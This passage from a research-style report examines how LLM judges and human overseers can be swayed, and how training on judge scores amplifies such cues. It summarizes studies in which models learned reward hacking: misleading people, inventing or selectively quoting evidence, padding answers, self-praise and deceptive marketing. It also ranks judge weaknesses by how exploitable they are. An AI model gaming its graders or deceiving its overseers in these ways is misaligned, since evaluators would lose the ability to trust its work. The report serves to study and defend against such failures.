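| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% and 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, although a simpler prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. In those pairs, the critic mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions, for instance by giving an input on which a program fails.

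In the last two pairs, the judges checked less themselves once a critic had spoken. They summarized its opinion as testimony, much as the tool-using judges deferred to a note from an expert. These critics were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Because the same two pairs had both problems, the experiment cannot show which one mattered more. The debater's lead in solving problems did not explain the difference, since it was about as large in the first pair as in the fourth.

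In the three pairs that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases whether it saw the full exchange or only the opening statements, so further argument added almost nothing. A second supporter of the solution was no substitute for the critic in the two pairs where the researchers tried one. The benefit came from one independent check that the judge was willing to verify. The study measured this checking directly but did not measure the effect of rhetoric.

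### What an opponent can and cannot answer

An opponent can counter a tactic that depends on missing information by quoting the passage that a consultant left out, giving an input that breaks a program, or pointing out that a cited book does not exist. This works only if the opponent has the missing information and the judge can confirm it. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. The opponent could say that this version was false, but the judge would see only conflicting claims.

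Some true answers are also hard to demonstrate. In the story experiment, 26% of the wrongly judged debates involved a right answer that quotations could not easily establish. Debate theorists worry about a more serious version of this problem, the obfuscated argument, which is persuasive but hard to evaluate. If a long chain of plausible steps contains an error that nobody can find, an honest opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to say which step is wrong.

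An opponent can do less about a judge's reaction to form. If a judge prefers longer arguments, the honest side can match the length but gains little by objecting to it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that a critic in training won almost every debate by writing longer critiques, until they limited its word count. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges often favored the answer in one particular position, and did so more in debates than when answering alone. Whoever designs the procedure has to correct for these biases by limiting length or varying the order of the answers.

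None of these studies added an angry tone, flattery or a plea for pity to one side of a finished debate and then let the other side object. An objection might help a judge that had missed the tactic. It would probably do little for judges like those that accepted statistics they could recognize as impossible, because they already had the relevant information. An objection could even harm the honest side if the judge rejects every citation, because that side's real sources would look just as suspicious.

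Having an opponent doesn't cancel out a difference in skill either. Most of these experiments use two copies of one model, so neither side is the better advocate. In the debate formula, a 200-point advantage for the truth disappears if the model defending the wrong answer is 200 points more persuasive, and the judge is then right only half the time. In the divided appeals, the legal advocates were different models, and the stronger one won more often even though the judge heard both sides.

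## Which weaknesses matter most when models are trained on a judge's verdicts

A judge's weakness that is barely noticeable in single verdicts can end up affecting almost every answer from a model trained on those verdicts. A cue that sways an LLM judge marking an exam affects one grade, but in training the judge scores many thousands of answers from the same model, and each round makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Answers that happen to contain the cue get extra credit, so the model learns to use it more often. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score rises but the work does not improve.

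### How a small preference grows

Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 1 and adds 0.05 to any answer that contains a certain stock phrase. The model uses the phrase in 2% of its answers. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the probability of every answer by e^score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the phrase makes no difference to quality, then after t rounds:

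odds of the phrase = (0.02/0.98) × e^(0.05t)

The phrase appears in 20% of answers after 50 rounds of training, 75% after 100 and more than 99% after 200. In a single comparison, its bonus could change the verdict only if the other answer was less than 0.05 ahead. Halving the bonus would only double the number of rounds needed to reach the same percentages.

Training can't make a phrase more common if the model never writes it, because there is nothing to reward. A phrase that lowers the score for the rest of the answer by more than 0.05 disappears during training.

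Researchers who train models against LLM judges often use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which can make a small bonus count as much as a large one. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and GRPO compares each score with the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If eight answers all deserve a score of 0.60, but two contain the phrase and get 0.65, those two have an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. A bonus of 0.005 instead of 0.05 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation of the scores cancels the size of the bonus. The size matters only when the answers also differ in other ways.

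Training also removes whatever a judge dislikes. When Lukassen and colleagues tested the judges of 2026, an angry tone and an invented citation overturned the most verdicts, but the judges chose against the answers that contained them. A model trained on those verdicts would soon stop writing angrily or inventing such citations. But if the judges react to real citations in the same way, the model would also learn not to name its sources.

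### Scores that move without changing the verdict

A cue can also move a judge's score without changing its verdict. This often happened with the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested. Claiming that a majority favored an answer raised the median model's probability for that answer by 0.10 on average, twice the bonus in the example. Sending the same prompt twice moved the probability by only 0.003.

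Some developers use this kind of score as a reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges score answers from 0 to 9. They used the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, as the reward because it separates answers more finely than a whole number does. If a cue shifts some of the judge's probability from 7 to 8, the reward rises even if 7 is still the most likely score.

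### Training on stand-ins for human approval

The best early evidence on human judges comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on human judgments usually scores the answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after this training. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, given the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it.

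Two reading models were trained with different reward models, one built from people's ratings of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the few simple tests people tend to write.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
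|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, yet people approved more of their work. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself, and those models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward led the other models to mislead people.

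The reading models learned to argue for wrong answers more consistently, quote selectively and hide errors of cause and effect. They had also invented evidence before training, but people found the invented evidence more convincing afterward. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests, even though the model had never seen them.

Three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens carefully, so many evaluators probably relied on the argument. With more time, they might have caught more errors. The models were also small and are now old. But the study shows that a weakness can pass from people to a reward model and then back to people, as we would expect if models share human weaknesses.

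### What grew when LLM judges did the scoring

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions to measure how its answers changed when an LLM judge scored them against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models then assessed the answers.

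After the model received medical training with the more accurate judge, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The table shows how the panel's ratings changed on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
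| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The answers became much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The rubrics encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A model could therefore gain by adding a relevant claim and lose little if the claim was false.

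Some of the fall in overall quality may reflect the panel's preferences. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and later models from the same three companies penalize padding even when the content is unchanged. No human readers compared the answers. The rise in false claims is harder to explain by the panel's preferences.

As training went on, a larger share of the model's apparent gains also came from the weaker judge's mistakes. Before training, that judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, among the criteria it newly credited during training, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

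The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that the answer had only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the required one. A model trained on a better judge's verdicts therefore has fewer mistakes to exploit, but they are of the same kinds.

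When the judge is an audience, training increases other features. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to win over simulated customers and voters. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

### How soon training finds a cue

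Real judges have many weaknesses at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by creating a weakness themselves. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer normally, and a second copy checked for a single cue that earned the answer a bonus of 0.5. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the total score and recorded the step at which it began to exploit the bonus.

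They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. This is the odds that a successful answer contains the cue, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful answer does. A value of 1 means the cue is equally common in both.

| Cue | Task | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
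| Particular words | Following instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Particular format | Following instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

Within each task, the model took longer to find cues that had mostly appeared in unsuccessful answers. This fits the simple formula, because the lower scores of those answers cancel part of the bonus. The model did not exploit blessing phrases on instruction-following tasks or the format on medical questions. Wang and colleagues think these cues were too rare for the model to find in time.

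The evidence comes from only six successful runs. The bonus was also large compared with the ordinary score of 0.5, above which the researchers counted an answer as a success. The order stayed the same with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but a real judge's preference may be much weaker.

Self-praise, the cue that took longest to find, did the most damage. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the model that learned to praise itself scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 after the same training without a bonus. On medical questions, it scored 36.1 instead of 47.4.

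Two monitors that examined the training record one step at a time also missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. An agent that compared early answers with late ones found it in all six, usually within about 20 steps of when it began. Comparing answers can expose a phrase that looks innocent in one answer but is suspicious when it appears in most of them.

### Errors that other judges share

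A second judge catches these habits only if it makes different mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how likely each prompt was to change the verdicts of typed decision models and of the 2026 LLM judges. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.95, so mostly the same prompts swayed both kinds of judge.

The judges did not always fail together. On prompts where a judge of one kind changed its verdict, a judge of the other kind also did so 27% of the time, compared with 10% on the other prompts. Part of the correlation probably arises because the tests combine cues on better answers with cues on worse ones, as with emotional tone. At least five of the eight typed decision models are also adapted LLMs from the Qwen family. Replacing an LLM judge with a typed decision model, or adding one as a check, may therefore offer less protection than their different designs suggest.

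An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how far a shared weakness can spread. They trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, only some of which reasoned before scoring. Both kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on ordinary answers. Liu and colleagues then trained other models on the small judges' scores and had gpt-oss-120b assess the resulting models.

When models were trained on small judges that did not reason, those judges' scores kept rising while the scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall, so a developer could see that something was wrong. When the judges reasoned, both sets of scores rose, but a model based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned a formula for misleading its judges. The formula also worked on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where the model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons, ahead of much stronger models. The researchers discovered by reading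 the outputs that all three judges had been wrong to approve of the model's work.

One remedy is to vary the criteria that the judge applies during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignored a random selection of each rubric's criteria at every step. This raised a stronger judge's scores on new questions by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another, and dropping 30 to 50% of the criteria worked best. The method makes particular criteria harder to exploit, but the stronger judge's scores cannot reveal a weakness that both judges share.

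### Human overseers

People could provide a more independent check, but AI can also be very persuasive to them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. AI shifted opinions on UK policies 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions. It was still 4.1 points ahead after the debaters had practiced against it. In a separate test, AI increased charity donations over a neutral conversation by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

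The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Emphatic wording does not explain the advantage, because the AI used fewer emphatic words than people did.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Mahmoud and colleagues found that training against LLM judges also makes models produce more claims, including more false ones. A model that learned this habit from an LLM judge would therefore have a good chance of persuading the person checking the judge's work.

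Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI could influence the people who audit it, but they did not test auditors. Their participants gave opinions on policy questions that had no correct answer, and did not hear from an opponent. An auditor with time, sources and a reason to be suspicious should be harder to sway. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 to 1.9 points within five to ten months, but that would not help an auditor who decides straight after reading.

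Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate in 2018, regards this kind of training as a serious danger. In November 2026 he warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Wen and colleagues cite a 2019 version of the argument, in which training meant to keep AI under control leads people to believe wrongly that they are in control.

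The training runs support the first part of this argument, since models repeatedly learned to raise their scores through padding, fabrication and flattery, without doing better work. The runs provide little evidence about a takeover or its timing, because the models were small and learned these tactics only to score higher on the task they were given.

### Ranking the weaknesses

Five tests help to compare the weaknesses:

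- **Harm:** how much the weakness leads judges to approve wrong answers. This does more damage in training than rejecting right answers, which only withholds a reward, as Elasky and colleagues point out.
- **Discovery:** how easily training finds the weakness.
- **Spread:** how many kinds of judge have it.
- **Detection:** how hard it is for a developer to notice that a model is exploiting it.
- **Reply:** how well the tactic survives an opponent's answer.

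In the table, M marks a rating based on measurements and I marks one inferred from related results. All the ratings are rough judgments. The table ranks weaknesses by how much harm they do and how likely the model is to find them, because an undiscovered weakness does no damage in training. Among tied weaknesses, those that are harder to detect rank higher, because developers can correct what they notice.

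| Weakness | Harm | Discovery | Spread | Detection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crediting many claims without checking them | High (M) | Easy (M) | Wide (M) | Medium (M) | Medium (I) |
| 2. Accepting selective or invented evidence | High (M) | Medium (M) | Medium (M) | Hard (M) | Weak (M) |
| 3. Favoring length, lists, jargon or flattery of the user | Medium (M) | Easy (M) | Medium (M) | Easy (I) | Strong (M) |
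| 4. Penalizing honest doubt | Medium (M) | Medium (I) | Medium (M) | Medium (I) | Medium (I) |
| 5. Trusting claims of approval, including self-praise | High (M) | Hard (M) | Medium (M) | Easy (M) | Medium (I) |
| 6. Rewarding pleas and emotional tone | Low (M) | Hard (I) | Narrow (M) | Easy (I) | Medium (I) |

Unchecked claims matter most because they sway people as well as weak and strong LLM judges. They can be detected, since the panel noticed the decline once it stopped using the rubric. An opponent can refute any one false claim but may not have room to refute them all.

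Selective evidence is the hardest to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF models. An opponent with access to the source is a much better defense, as Khan and colleagues showed in their story experiment. In the three pairs of models where Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped, the critic reduced approval of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points.

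The third weakness is a set of preferences that differ between judges. The LLM judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Newer judges penalize padding, so a model trained on their verdicts might flatter users without becoming wordy. Developers can easily count words and lists, but debate training by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues showed that an opponent's reply does little to counter a preference for length.

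Judges' tendency to penalize doubt ranks fourth because no training run described here measured its effect on hedging. A model trained on the verdicts of judges like those in EMBER would probably stop admitting uncertainty, which would benefit its wrong answers most.

Pleas come last because they raised scores only slightly or lowered them, and because judges penalized emotional tones. The table omits answer order because a model in training cannot control where its answer appears.

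### Reasons for a different order

The ranking would change if models became better at finding weaknesses. The small model in the experiment by Wang and colleagues discovered self-praise by chance, after more than 450 steps. A more capable model might work out from the task that a judge trusts claims of approval, and try them immediately. The ranking should then give less weight to how easily a weakness is discovered and more to how much harm it does, which would move claims of approval up to third place or higher. Such claims can do a lot of harm, since a false note from an expert swayed even the tool-using judges that Brown and colleagues tested. Anyone who shares Christiano's concern about models that understand their grading has reason to prefer this revised ranking.

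The ranking also depends on the setting. If the judge cannot see the sources and no opponent can quote them, selective evidence loses its main disadvantage and probably belongs in first place. If nobody trains on the verdicts, as when a company uses a judge to choose between finished answers, it doesn't matter whether a model would discover a tactic during training. Emotional tone and citations would then move to the top because they change the most verdicts, and the judge would mark down good answers that happen to be bad-tempered or to name a source.

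More training runs could also change this ranking. Only the experiment by Wang and colleagues isolates single cues, and it used bonuses that the researchers added. A better test would train the same model against several real judges, record how often each cue appears during training, and have people check the answers against the sources. It could show whether unchecked claims increase faster than flattery or false confidence when all three can be rewarded.
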